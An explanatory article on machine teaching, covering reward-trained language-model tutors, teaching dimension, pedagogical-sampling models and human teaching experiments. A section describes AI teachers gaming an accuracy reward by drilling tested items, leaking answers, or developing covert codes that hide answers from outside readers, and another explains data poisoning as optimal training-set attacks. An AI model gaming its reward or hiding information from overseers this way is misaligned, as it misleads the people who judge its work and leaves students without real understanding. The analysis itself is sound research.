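# What an AI learns to do when it is rewarded for its student's accuracy

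## The set-up: a teacher scored by its student's test

Machine teaching is a branch of computer science that studies how to choose a lesson for a particular student. A machine learning system starts with data and looks for a model that fits them, whereas a teacher starts with the model the student should learn and looks for data that will produce it. The student may be a program or a person. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a geologist who can sort rocks into igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic. The geologist cannot put that ability straight into a student's head, and so has to pick rock samples that will teach it.

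Developers now build such teachers out of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and train them with rewards when their students do well on a later test. The *teacher* is the system that earns the reward, the *student* is the person or model it teaches, the *lesson* is everything the teacher sends, and the *test* is the set of questions that decide the reward. *Downstream accuracy* is the share of test questions the student gets right after the lesson. A student can score well by understanding the material or just by being given the answers, so it is far from obvious what a teacher rewarded only for accuracy will learn to do.

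The problem reaches beyond schools, because people who must judge the work of AI systems stronger than themselves may have to learn from those systems. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of machine-checked code that no human has read through. Somebody or something still has to teach mathematicians why the theorem is true. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes models that teach in this way and count as successful when the student understands. The form of the help also matters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) finds that people checking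 facts with an AI assistant relied on it too much when they saw its verdicts and explanations, while seeing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust.

### The objective

The teacher picks the lesson that gives the student the highest expected test score, after subtracting what the lesson costs:

$$\max_{D}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{q\sim Q}\big[\,A_D(q)\,\big]\;-\;\lambda\,\mathrm{cost}(D)$$

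Here $D$ is the lesson and $Q$ is the distribution from which the examiner draws each question $q$. The term $A_D(q)$ is 1 if the student answers $q$ correctly after the lesson and 0 if not, so its expected value is the downstream accuracy. The cost may count hours, examples, words, or any other resource the lesson uses. The number $\lambda$ is the smallest gain in accuracy that justifies one more unit of cost.

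*Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (Zhu, 2013) gives an early general version of this set-up, in which the teacher minimizes the sum of the student's future loss and the effort of teaching. The loss is the student's distance from a target model that the teacher already knows. Zhu and colleagues later allowed the teacher to use the student's error on a set of evaluation questions instead, which helps with goals like "understands fractions", where nobody can write down the target model. The teacher is then rewarded only for the student's answers to the tested questions, rather than for bringing the student's whole state of belief close to the truth, so the student's wrong ideas about everything else don't reduce the teacher's reward.

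The cost term can make it best for the teacher to show nothing at all. In one of Zhu's examples, a student must decide which of two bell curves, centred at −1/4 and +1/4, produces the numbers it sees. The correct answer is the curve at −1/4. The teacher may show any numbers between $-d$ and $d$, and each one adds $c$ to the cost term. The best lesson repeats the leftmost permitted number, $-d$, about $\frac{1}{d}\log(\frac{d}{c}-1)$ times. If $c$ is as large as $d$, the best number of repetitions is zero, and the student keeps the fifty-fifty opinion it started with.

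The best lesson also depends on how the student learns, and it is sometimes false. Suppose the rule to teach is $y = x$ and the teacher may send only one example. A student that fits a line through the origin by ordinary least squares learns the rule from the point (1, 1). A student that uses ridge regression, a common method that shrinks estimates towards zero, learns $y = x/2$ from the same point if the shrinkage weight is 1. The remedy that Zhu and colleagues derive is to send the false point (1, 2), from which this student learns exactly $y = x$. The objective doesn't require lessons to be true, so if truth matters, somebody has to add it as a restriction on what the teacher may send.

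### Training a teacher by reward

Zhu describes the teacher in this theory as "almost omnipotent". It knows the target, every hypothesis the student might hold, and how the student will respond to any set of examples. Nobody knows a person or a language model that well. At the opposite extreme, Zhu and colleagues consider a teacher that treats the student as a black box, gives it lessons, and observes only how well it does afterwards.

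Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A system produces an output, a program computes a numerical score for it, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable. For a tutor, the output is an explanation or a whole conversation, and the reward is the student's test score minus any penalties. Much of the method's appeal is that developers do not have to specify what good teaching looks like, but for the same reason, training strengthens whatever raised the reward, even if it was not good teaching.

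A training run can take thousands of lessons, each followed by a test, and few schools could supply enough students. Developers therefore use a language model as a simulated student. Some prompt the model to play the role. The prompts in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) tell a model to act as much like a student as possible, and some also describe the student's personality. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) instead used a small model with no role to play, reasoning that its mistakes would then be real.

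The choice of simulated student affects the resulting teacher. In a proof of concept, *StudentSim* (2026) compared three chess tutors with the same starting point, and competitive players rated their advice without knowing which tutor had written it. The tutor trained against a purpose-built student simulator did best. The one trained with OpenAI's general model GPT-5.4 in the student's role made markedly more severe factual errors. It was also less accurate than the third tutor, which had received no reinforcement learning, so rewards from a poor stand-in can make a tutor worse.

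### Four ways to raise the score

Suppose a multiplication test includes 17 × 24. The teacher might help the student understand a method that works for any pair of numbers, in which case the student would also do well on 23 × 31. Or it might drill the student on the products that the test usually contains. This second approach is *answer-shaping*, which raises the score on the tested questions but not on related, untested ones.

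The teacher could also hand over the solution, which is called *leakage*. Macina and colleagues count it as leakage even when the tutor withholds the final answer but leaves only trivial work. Telling a student "It comes to 340 plus 68, now add them" leaks almost as much as saying "408".

A *code* is harder to spot because the lesson conveys the answer through something other than what it says. If the test is multiple choice, an opening "Hello" could stand for the first option and "Welcome" for the second, and an outsider could read the whole lesson without finding the answer. A code can develop without anyone planning it. If some habit of phrasing happens to tip the student towards the right option, rewarding the teacher for the student's score will strengthen that habit. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) describes a reward with a partial safeguard. One term measures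 how probable the correct solution is for the student after it reads the explanation. A second term favours explanations in which the student would find every step plausible given only the question and what it already knows.

All of these routes can end with the student writing 408, so an examiner has to change the test to tell them apart. A working definition of *understanding* is therefore accuracy that lasts when the questions are new, time has passed, and the teacher and its words are gone. The examiner can use new questions to detect a student who has memorized particular products, and can take the lesson away to detect one who was reading the answer from it, whether in plain words or in code.

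The case for delay comes from psychology. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines learning as relatively permanent changes that support long-term retention and transfer to new contexts, and performance as what can be observed during instruction or just after it. It collects decades of experiments in which the two differ. In a 1969 ladder-climbing study, people who rested more than they practised climbed better during training than people who practised more than they rested, but the second group had caught up by a later test. In a 1929 study of word lists, one group stopped as soon as it could recall every word, while another went on until it had done twice as many trials. A test at the point of mastery could not have distinguished the groups, but the group that continued remembered more on tests up to 28 days later.

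Under this definition, understanding is a matter of degree and depends on which changes have been tried. A student may handle nine changes and fail on the tenth. Experimenters can measure reliability under change in both people and programs. It is much less clear how to measure whether someone sees why their answers are right, and people may well sometimes answer reliably without seeing this.

### A course with 100 skills

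An example with invented numbers illustrates how much depends on the test. A course has 100 skills, and the teacher has 20 hours. Each skill takes an hour to teach by itself, but a general method that covers 60 of them takes 15 hours to teach.

If the exam always covers the same ten skills, the teacher can drill those ten and finish in ten hours. Teaching the method also works, since it should cover about six of the ten and the teacher can add the other four one by one. If the examiner draws questions from all 100 skills each time, the expected score is the share of the course that the student knows.

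| Exam | Lesson | Hours | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same 10 skills | Drill those 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Always the same 10 skills | General method plus about 4 skills | about 19 | 100% |
| Drawn afresh from all 100 | Drill 20 skills | 20 | 20% |
| Drawn afresh from all 100 | General method plus 5 skills | 20 | 65% |

Both students score the same on the fixed exam, so the rewards differ only in the penalty for time. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per hour, drilling earns $1 - 10\lambda$ and the method earns about $1 - 19\lambda$, so drilling earns more whenever $\lambda$ is above zero. On an exam drawn from the whole course, however, the drilled student scores 10% and the other about 64%.

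The result can reverse even when only part of the exam is new. Suppose each hour deducts half a percentage point, and one question in ten comes from the whole course while the rest cover the usual ten skills. Drilling those ten skills scores 91%, or 86 after a 5-point deduction for time. The method with four extra skills scores 96.4%, or 86.9 after a 9.5-point deduction. This small lead disappears if each hour deducts a full point.

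The deduction for teaching time matters on the fresh exam too. There, teaching the method raises accuracy by four points per hour, and teaching single skills raises it by one. If each hour takes more than one point off the teacher's score, the teacher should stop after the method. If it takes off more than four, the teacher should teach nothing, as in Zhu's example of the two curves. All of this assumes there is a general method worth teaching. If those 15 hours covered only a dozen skills, drilling would be the better choice on both exams, and a fresh exam would only spread the drilling over more of the course.

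Real exams fall between the two. Neal (2013), in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, notes that a year's exam often repeats 20% or more of the previous year's questions. Jennings and Bearak (2014), in *“Teaching to the Test” in the NCLB Era*, examined mathematics and reading tests from three US states and found that a small number of the skills in the official standards typically and predictably carried a substantial fraction of the points.

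### Four questions for every case

Researchers have studied teachers of this kind in mathematical proofs, laboratory games, training runs with simulated students, and schools. These settings differ so much that a success in one may mean little in another. Four questions help to compare them. Is the student an idealized learner, a language model or a person? What does the test contain, when does the student take it, and what may the student keep during it? What may the teacher send, which could be anything from a few correctly labelled examples to free conversation? And what kind of lesson was rewarded most?

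## Teaching a threshold with two examples

The oldest results concern an idealized student learning a rule with one unknown number. For example, a post office has 999 parcels in a row, from lightest to heaviest. Every parcel from some point onwards carries a surcharge, and the student has to learn where that point is. The surcharge may start at any of the 999 parcels or apply to none of them, so there are 1,000 possible thresholds. The teacher knows the right one but may only point to parcels and say truthfully whether each one carries the surcharge. The test covers all 999 parcels.

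A *concept* is a rule that sorts items into members and non-members. The *concept class* is the set of concepts the student considers possible, here the 1,000 thresholds. The *version space* is the set of concepts in the class that fit every example so far. When the student learns that parcel 300 pays nothing, it drops the 300 thresholds up to that point and keeps the other 700.

A *teaching set* is a set of labelled examples that leaves only the intended concept in the version space. Suppose the surcharge starts at parcel 450. The teacher can say that parcel 449 has no surcharge, which rules out every lower threshold, and that parcel 450 has one, which rules out every higher threshold. The student then answers correctly for all 999 parcels, including the 997 that the teacher never mentioned.

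Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, define the *teaching dimension* of a class as the number of examples that its hardest concept needs when the teacher chooses them as well as possible:

$$\mathrm{TD}(C)=\max_{c\in C}\;\min_{T\in\mathcal{T}(c)}|T|$$

Here $\mathcal{T}(c)$ is the collection of all teaching sets for the concept $c$, and $|T|$ is the number of examples in a teaching set $T$. For the parcels the teaching dimension is 2, though one example is enough if every parcel pays or none does. Goldman and Kearns also require the lesson to work for any student that never contradicts an example. Without that condition, teacher and student could agree beforehand that pointing to parcel 450 means the threshold is 450, whether or not the teacher says that parcel pays.

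Zhu and colleagues compare this teacher with two ways of learning without one. They count the examples a student needs to place a threshold on a continuous line to within a thousandth of the line's length. If the examples arrive at random, the student needs about 1,000, because $n$ random examples leave gaps of roughly $1/n$ between neighbours and the threshold could be anywhere in its gap. A student who chooses its own questions needs about ten, because it can ask about the middle of the remaining interval and halve it each time. The teacher knows where the threshold is and needs only two examples at any precision.

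| Who chooses the examples | Precision of 1/1,000 | Precision of 1/1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | about 1,000 | about 1,000,000 |
| The student, by halving | about 10 | about 20 |
| The teacher | 2 | 2 |

When the test covers fewer parcels, a less precise lesson can earn the same reward. Suppose the test covers only parcels 100, 200 and so on up to 900. The teacher could show parcel 400, which doesn't pay, and parcel 500, which does. The student would get all nine questions right, even though 100 thresholds would still be possible. The pair that identifies the exact threshold also takes two examples and earns the same reward, so this teacher has no reason to prefer it.

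### What the student has to know already

Two examples are enough only because the student already knows that the rule is a threshold. If it thought the heaviest parcels might be exempt, the surcharge could apply to any unbroken run of parcels. Parcels 449 and 450 would then show where the run starts but not where it ends, and the teacher would have to add that parcel 999 pays. If the student thought that any combination of parcels might pay, the two examples would settle only those two parcels and leave $2^{997}$ possible rules, so the teacher would have to label all 999. Zhu and colleagues compare the lesson to an encoded message and the student's way of learning to the decoder. In the parcel example, the message can be short because the decoder already contains everything about the rule except where the threshold lies.

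A class can also be simple to describe and still hard to teach. *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (2019) gives the example of a class over $m$ items that contains every concept with exactly one member, plus the empty concept, which has none. Suppose at most one of 100 parcels contains a battery. If parcel 37 contains it, the teacher only has to give that one example. If no parcel does, the teacher has to give all 100 negative examples, because after 99 the battery could still be in the last parcel.

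Goldman and Kearns prove that no class with the same number of concepts can have a higher teaching dimension. They also prove that removing one concept from any class that reaches this maximum lowers the dimension to 1, and in this class that concept is the empty one. Other definitions give smaller numbers by relying on conventions. In *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015), the empty concept needs no examples once the others have been set aside.

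Identifying a concept exactly is a stricter goal than scoring well on a test. Suppose there is no battery, and a student who has had no lesson picks one of the 101 possibilities at random. It will almost certainly pick the wrong concept, but it will be wrong about at most one parcel, so its expected accuracy is just over 99%. Showing it all 100 parcels would add slightly less than one percentage point, about half of it from the last parcel. If the teacher is penalized more than a hundredth of a percentage point for each example, it maximizes its expected reward by showing none.

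Even a teacher who knows everything about the student may struggle to find the shortest lesson. Goldman and Kearns show that this task is equivalent to the minimum set cover problem, which is to cover a collection of objects with as few sets as possible. Here the objects are the wrong concepts, and each example covers the ones it rules out. The problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A simple shortcut is to choose, at each step, the example that rules out the most remaining wrong concepts. According to *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching* (Chen, Singla and colleagues, 2018), the resulting lesson's length is within a logarithmic factor of the shortest possible.

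### Lessons and attacks

Zhu's formulation, which the previous section described in words, extends all this to less rigid students and to other costs:

$$\min_{D}\;\;\mathrm{loss}(\hat f_D,\theta^*)+\mathrm{effort}(D)$$

Here $\hat f_D$ is the student's state after lesson $D$, and $\theta^*$ is the target. The teaching dimension arises as a special case when the student spreads its belief evenly over the version space, the loss is the logarithm of the number of concepts left, and each example adds a fixed penalty. The loss reaches zero when one concept remains, and if the penalty is small enough, the best lesson is a smallest teaching set.

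A different effort term can change which examples are best. Zhu considers a student, perhaps a child or a robot, who has trouble telling similar items apart. Let the effort be $c/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the gap between the two examples, so closer pairs take more effort. The teacher then minimizes $\log\varepsilon + c/\varepsilon$, which is lowest at $\varepsilon=c$. Two examples are still enough, but they should now be a distance $c$ apart.

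The target doesn't have to be true either. If an attacker replaces $\theta^*$ with a false rule $\theta^\dagger$, the same optimization becomes *data poisoning*, which means tampering with training data so that a system learns what the attacker wants. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, write the attack in this form, with the effort measured as the amount of change to the original data $D_0$:

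$$\min_{D}\;\;\mathrm{loss}(\hat f_D,\theta^\dagger)+\mathrm{effort}(D,D_0)$$

One of their examples uses the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. A straight line fitted to the real figures falls by 0.1 days a year, a sign of warming. An imaginary attacker wants to hide this trend by altering the yearly figures. The best attack spreads alterations across the record if the attacker's effort is measured as the sum of the squared changes, but alters a single year if it is measured as the sum of the absolute changes. In another example, the attacker alters the measurements of 1,600 wines so that quality seems to depend on alcohol alone.

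The post office student would be safe from such an attack if the teacher had to label every parcel truthfully. The true threshold fits every true example, so it never leaves the version space, and a hostile teacher could at most leave the student ignorant. Truthful labels don't protect a student who never considered the true rule, because every concept it could end up with is wrong.

### How people taught a robot

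People who taught according to the teaching dimension would start with examples at the boundary. Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011), in *How Do Humans Teach*, asked 31 people to teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Each participant first arranged photographs of objects along a ruler, from least to most graspable, and wrote "graspable" or "not graspable" on the back of each. They then showed photographs to the robot one at a time, with instructions to use as few as they felt necessary. The robot followed movements with its gaze but, unknown to the participants, learned nothing. The experiment therefore shows which examples people choose, but not whether those examples help anyone learn.

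Nobody started at or near the boundary. Twenty participants began with the object they had rated most graspable, six with the least graspable, and five with something else. Participants used about eight cards on average. When the researchers asked why they hadn't begun at the boundary, most said they had wanted to start with clear examples.

Sixteen people could say whatever they liked, while the other 15 could say only "graspable" or "not graspable". Three of those who could speak freely showed only graspable objects and explained what made them graspable. Nobody in the restricted group did this. Khan and colleagues speculate that the three thought they had already stated the rule and saw no need for negative examples.

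In machine learning, curriculum learning means starting with easy cases and moving on to hard ones. Some evidence suggests that it helps human students too. Khan and colleagues cite an experiment in which Japanese listeners became better at distinguishing the English sounds "r" and "l" when their training began with exaggerated versions.

### A student who may look at the wrong feature

Khan and colleagues explain the preference for clear cases by noting that everyday objects have many features. For example, a teacher might label a cat graspable and a slightly larger dog not graspable. Both are close to the boundary, but a student could conclude that the rule is about barking.

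In the model, every item has a value between 0 and 1 on each of many features. Only one feature matters, and an item is graspable if its value on that feature is at least 1/2. The student attends to one feature at a time and guesses a threshold on it, choosing at random among the guesses that fit the examples. The teacher shows one graspable item at $1/2+s$ and one non-graspable item at $1/2-s$, so each is a distance $s$ from the true threshold.

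The remaining thresholds on the relevant feature fill the interval between the two examples, which has length $2s$. On an irrelevant feature they fill the interval between whatever values the two items happen to have. Let $c$ be the total length of all these irrelevant intervals. A guess on the relevant feature leads to an average error of $s/2$, while a guess on an irrelevant one is wrong half the time. Weighting the two errors by the lengths of their intervals gives the student's expected error, or risk:

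$$R(s)=\frac{2s\cdot\frac{s}{2}+c\cdot\frac12}{2s+c}=\frac{2s^2+c}{2(2s+c)}$$

If the examples are very close together, hardly any guesses about the right feature are left, and the student will probably pick a wrong one. Moving them apart makes the right feature more likely but the threshold less precise. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best compromise:

$$s^*=\frac{\sqrt{c^2+2c}-c}{2}$$

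| Spread on irrelevant features, $c$ | Best distance, $s^*$ | Risk at the boundary | Risk at the best distance | Risk at the extremes, $s=1/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | approaches 0 | approaches 0 | 25% |
| 1 | about 0.37 | 50% | 36.6% | 37.5% |
| 10 | about 0.48 | 50% | 47.7% | 47.7% |

The boundary pair is perfect when there are no irrelevant features, but it leaves the student guessing if there are any. Two randomly chosen items differ by 1/3 on average on each irrelevant feature, so $c=10$ corresponds to about 30 such features. With that many, even the best pair teaches very little, and the student has to learn mostly from later examples.

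Those later examples mainly rule out irrelevant features. A feature remains a candidate only if all the positive examples lie on one side of all the negative ones. With four of each, an irrelevant feature meets this condition by chance in only 2 of 70 arrangements. If there are 99 irrelevant features, $c$ averages 33 after two examples but only about 0.3 after eight. With these averages, the formula gives a best distance of about 0.49 after two examples and about 0.27 after eight. The teacher should therefore start with clear cases and gradually approach the boundary.

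The model also implies that people should start at the boundary when items differ in only one way. *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) reports a follow-up in which 32 people taught a rule about plain lines instead of everyday objects. This time 56% started at the boundary, and 19% went from easy to hard.

That is a large shift in the predicted direction, but irrelevant features may not be the only reason. People may be less certain where graspable objects end than where long lines begin, and so avoid showing cases they might label wrongly. The model also doesn't explain why many teachers worked along the row from one end to the other. In Zhu's figures, they made up 42% of those who taught with objects and 25% of those who taught with lines.

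The explanation also depends on the teacher having limited control. Zhu notes that a teacher who could match the two items on every irrelevant feature would again need just two examples, such as two boxes identical except for a slight difference in size. The participants had photographs of assorted objects and, under the model's assumptions, considered only graspability when choosing among them.

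### What a wrong model of the student costs

So the boundary pair is ideal for one student and useless for another, and a teacher who has misjudged the student may not notice. *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (Devidze, Mansouri et al., 2020) studies which misjudgements do the most damage. Its student gives each concept a weight, multiplies that weight by $1-\eta$ whenever an example contradicts the concept, and picks a concept with probability proportional to its weight. When the learning rate $\eta$ is 1, a single contradiction rules out a concept, as it does for the strict student from the post office.

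Suppose the teacher in the parcel example assumes $\eta=1$ when the true value is 0.5, and the student starts with equal weight on all 1,000 thresholds. Each wrong threshold contradicts exactly one of the two examples, so the lesson halves the weight of all 999 wrong thresholds and leaves the weight of the right one unchanged. The student's chance of picking the right threshold rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, and its expected error on the test stays at about 25%. To bring the error below one in a thousand, the teacher would have to show the pair 18 times.

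Devidze and colleagues prove that misjudging the learning rate can be much worse than misjudging the student's initial beliefs. For any given mistake about the rate, there are tasks in which the student's error remains at 1/2 or more, and others in which the lesson is needlessly long. But if the teacher's estimate of every initial weight is within 50% of the truth, the student's final error is at most three times the teacher's target. Mistakes about which features the student sees are also tolerable, provided that small shifts in the features rarely change the labels.

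They tested these results on a simulated student that had to tell moths from butterflies. A teacher that overestimated the learning rate left the student with a high error, mostly because it stopped teaching too soon. They suggest measuring the student's real progress during the lesson and using that to decide when to stop.

Watching the student's guesses may not help a teacher whose model of the student is already correct. Chen and colleagues prove that if the student has no preference among the concepts that fit the examples so far, a teacher who sees every guess needs just as many examples as one who plans the whole lesson in advance. Watching can shorten the lesson when the student's next guess depends on its current one, for instance because the student prefers small changes.

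All of these students can check an example against a rule without error, which people and language models cannot always do. Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo (2026), in *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors*, give the example of teaching the concept "numbers ending in 7". To rule out the rival concept "prime numbers", the teacher could show 27 as a member, since 27 isn't prime. But a student who mistakes 27 for a prime will keep the wrong concept. Showing 13 as a non-member is safer because 13 is easy to recognize as prime. Such mistakes are especially harmful for a strict student, who may discard the right concept and never return to it. A more cautious student counts how many examples each concept seems to fit and picks the one with the highest count.

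Telle and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, because stronger models make hardly any such slips. The concepts were the multiples of 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17, and each lesson was a single number divisible by exactly one of the five. The researchers first measured how often the model was wrong when asked whether each of the five divided a given number. They then gave it that number as a lesson and asked which of the five was the divisor. When the model could check a number reliably, it named the wrong divisor less than 10% of the time, and often never. A teacher who ignored these slips might choose numbers for which the error rate was often above 50% and sometimes 100%, although each of those numbers is a complete teaching set for a perfect student.

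## The rectangle game: examples chosen by a helpful teacher

The post office student only checks whether an example fits a rule. People usually also consider why the teacher picked that example. Suppose a museum opens either on Saturdays only or on both Saturdays and Sundays. A friend who knows the hours says, "You can go on Saturday." Both schedules fit what the friend said, but most people would expect the museum to be closed on Sunday, because otherwise the friend would have mentioned Sunday too.

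Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, modeled this kind of inference mathematically and tested the model on people. In the model, a teacher who knows the right hypothesis picks examples to help a student find it. The student knows the teacher is trying to help and takes this into account.

### Two equations that depend on each other

The first equation describes the teacher:

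$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d\mid h)\;\propto\;\big(P_{\text{student}}(h\mid d)\big)^{\alpha}$$

Here $h$ is the hypothesis to teach and $d$ is an example or a set of examples. In *pedagogical sampling*, the teacher chooses an example more often the more strongly it would lead the student to believe $h$. The number $\alpha$ controls how selective the teacher is. At $\alpha=0$ the teacher picks at random among the examples that are true of $h$, at $\alpha=1$ it picks in proportion to the student's resulting belief, and as $\alpha$ grows it approaches using only the best examples. Shafto and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 throughout. They point out that always using the best example makes sense only for a teacher who knows the student's beliefs exactly, and that spreading the choice over several good examples is safer.

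The second equation is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, applied by a student who assumes that the teacher follows the first equation:

$$P_{\text{student}}(h\mid d)=\frac{P_{\text{teacher}}(d\mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'}P_{\text{teacher}}(d\mid h')\,P(h')}$$

$P(h)$ is the student's belief in $h$ before the lesson. The student weighs each hypothesis by how likely the teacher would be to choose these examples if it were true.

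Each equation depends on the result of the other, so Shafto and colleagues solve them by iteration. They start with a teacher who picks examples at random and work out what a student would conclude. Then they work out what a teacher who expects those conclusions would choose, and repeat both steps until the numbers stop changing. The equations can have several solutions, and the starting point determines which one the iteration reaches. The model describes only the choices and conclusions people end up with, so it can apply to people who don't go through these rounds in their heads.

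### The museum, step by step

Saturday is day 1 and Sunday is day 2. The museum is open either on Saturday only, which is the concept {1}, or on both days, which is {1,2}. The student considers the two concepts equally likely, and the teacher may name one day on which the museum is open. Let $\alpha=1$.

A teacher who names an open day at random always says "1" if the concept is {1}, and says "1" half the time if it is {1,2}. A student who hears "1" therefore assigns {1} a probability of $1/(1+\frac12)=2/3$. A student who hears "2" would know the concept is {1,2}, because only {1,2} contains 2.

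Now suppose the teacher anticipates this student. If the truth is {1,2}, the student would assign it probability 1/3 after hearing "1" and probability 1 after hearing "2". The teacher chooses between the examples in proportion to these probabilities, so it says "1" only a quarter of the time. A student who expects such a teacher and hears "1" assigns {1} probability $1/(1+\frac14)=4/5$. If the teacher anticipates this new student, and the student expects that in turn, the probability rises to 6/7.

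| Round | How often a teacher of {1,2} says "1" | Student's belief in {1} on hearing "1" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 6/7 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8/9 |
| $n$ | $1/(2n+2)$ | $(2n+2)/(2n+3)$ |

In the limit, the teacher of {1,2} never says "1", so a student who hears "1" is certain of {1}. The student's belief in {1} approaches certainty faster when the teacher is more selective. With $\alpha=2$, it is 10/11 after one round and 122/123 after two. With $\alpha=0$, it stays at 2/3.

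The student hears the same true statement in every row. The post office student would keep both concepts and stay at 1/2. All the certainty beyond 2/3 comes from the student's trust that the teacher knows the hours and wants to convey them.

But trust doesn't change this student's answers. Suppose a test asks about each day and the student answers according to the likelier concept. After seeing "1", it answers that the museum is closed on Sunday, whether its belief is 2/3 or nearly 1. With a random teacher, it gets the Sunday question wrong a quarter of the time, so its downstream accuracy over the two questions is 87.5%. With the fully helpful teacher, it scores 100%, entirely because of the teacher's choice of day. When there are more than two possibilities, trust can also change the answers.

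### The experiment with rectangles

In the rectangle game, the concept is a rectangle somewhere on a square board. The teacher marks points, each truthfully labeled as inside or outside the rectangle. The student needs six well-placed points to be certain of the rectangle: two inside at opposite corners and one just outside each of the four sides. The model predicts that teacher and student can do well with only two. If both points are inside, the teacher should put them in opposite corners, and the student should draw the tightest rectangle around them. Any point outside should be close to an edge, where it rules out as many larger rectangles as possible.

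Shafto and colleagues tested this with 73 undergraduates in three groups. One group of 18 first acted as teachers, clicking on points that would help a learner find each rectangle on the screen. The analysis uses the trials in which they chose two points for each of 30 rectangles. A second group of 26 saw the same rectangles without teaching. Both groups then saw pairs of labelled points, which they believed a teacher had chosen to help them, and drew the rectangle they thought the teacher meant. The remaining 29 people had no teacher. They picked two points themselves, learned whether each was inside the rectangle, and then drew their guess.

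The teachers chose examples as the model predicts. To compare regions of different sizes, Shafto and colleagues calculated how many points fell in each region per unit of area. By this measure, the corners had a 0.87 share of the points inside the rectangle, and the rest of the rectangle had 0.13. For points outside the rectangle, the zone nearest the edge had 0.97, the middle zone 0.03 and the farthest zone 0.

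The learners' drawings mostly matched as well:

| Predicted pattern in the drawing | Taught first (18) | Told of a teacher (26) | Chose their own points (29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inside points lie in corners | yes | yes | no |
| Outside points lie close to the edge | yes | yes | no |
| With one point inside and one outside, the inside point lies in a corner | yes | no | no |

So people drew the conclusions that fit a helpful teacher only when they believed they had one, and for mixed pairs only if they had also just been teachers themselves. But the groups differed in more than what they believed, because a computer generated the "teacher's" points from a few set patterns, while the third group chose its own. The results also describe how people interpreted the points, not how often they found a correct rectangle.

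These teachers started at the boundary, which nobody did when teaching Khan and colleagues' robot about graspable objects. A rectangle on a board has only two dimensions, both relevant, and its edges are visible. Shafto and colleagues also applied their model to an earlier experiment by Avrahami and colleagues (1997), in which people taught categories of semicircles that were hard to tell apart. Those teachers preferred examples away from the boundary. The model produced similar choices once its student could misjudge what it saw, because an example near the boundary might then look like a member of the wrong category. This supports the suspicion that uncertainty about the boundary, as well as irrelevant features, kept the robot's teachers away from it.

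### Typical lengths and hidden causes

Many everyday concepts have typical members instead of clear boundaries. In the second experiment, 28 people looked at 27 cards, each showing a line between 8 and 22 millimetres long, with most lengths near the average of 14.5. Each person chose three cards to teach somebody else how the lengths were distributed. Nearly half chose one short, one medium and one long line. Three cards drawn at random would give that mixture about 18% of the time.

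Another 84 people then learned from sets of three cards, some chosen by those teachers and others drawn at random. Regardless of the true source, the researchers told half the learners that a teacher had chosen the cards and the other half that they were a random sample. This design separates the effect of the examples from the effect of believing that a teacher chose them much better than the rectangle game does. Each learner rated how likely each of nine new lines, 1 to 28 millimetres long, was to belong to the category.

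People who thought a teacher had chosen their cards accepted a narrower range of lengths, whether or not one had. This makes sense if a teacher would include the extremes, since lengths beyond those on the cards would then probably not belong. The narrowest range came from people who had random cards but thought a teacher had chosen them. Random triples tend to miss the extremes, so these people treated accidental gaps as information. The widest range came from people who had a teacher's well-spread cards but thought they were random.

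In the third experiment, 86 participants learned about causal links among sets of three events with invented names, such as "ziffing". One event might cause both of the others (a common cause), two might each cause the third (a common effect), or the first might cause the second and the second the third (a chain). Causes sometimes failed, and events sometimes happened by themselves. Thirty participants taught first, choosing two events to switch on so that a learner could watch what followed. To teach a common effect, for instance, the model favours switching on each of the two causes once. The model's predictions for the six possible pairs of events correlated with people's choices at 0.96 for the common effect, 0.94 for the chain and 0.97 for the common cause.

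The participants then judged demonstrations that fitted more than one structure. Suppose somebody switches on the same event twice, and both times the other two follow. The structure could be a common cause or a chain. But a teacher with a chain in mind would probably have used the second turn to switch on the middle event and show that only the last one follows, so repeating the first event suggests a common cause. Participants who thought a teacher had chosen the demonstration preferred the common cause. Those who thought they were watching somebody explore showed no significant preference in this case, although they did in another ambiguous one.

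Across the rectangle and causal experiments, people who had taught first showed all seven effects that the model predicts for learners, while those who had only been told about a teacher showed four. Shafto and colleagues suggest that it is hard to work out from scratch what a teacher would have done, and that people who have just taught can remember what they did. If so, many ordinary students will get less out of well-chosen examples than the model predicts.

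### When the teacher deserves less trust

The same observation can justify very different conclusions depending on who produced it. In *Learning from others*, Shafto, Goodman and Frank imagine a box with a light and two buttons. Bob presses both buttons at once, and the light comes on. The light might need only button A, only button B, or both, and we start out thinking these three explanations are equally likely. If Bob pressed at random, they remain equally likely. If he knows how the box works and only wants light, the third becomes more likely, because he could have pressed just one button if one were enough. Its probability is 1/2 if he chooses at random among the presses that work. If Bob is showing somebody how the box works, the probability is close to 1, because pressing an unnecessary button would confuse the student.

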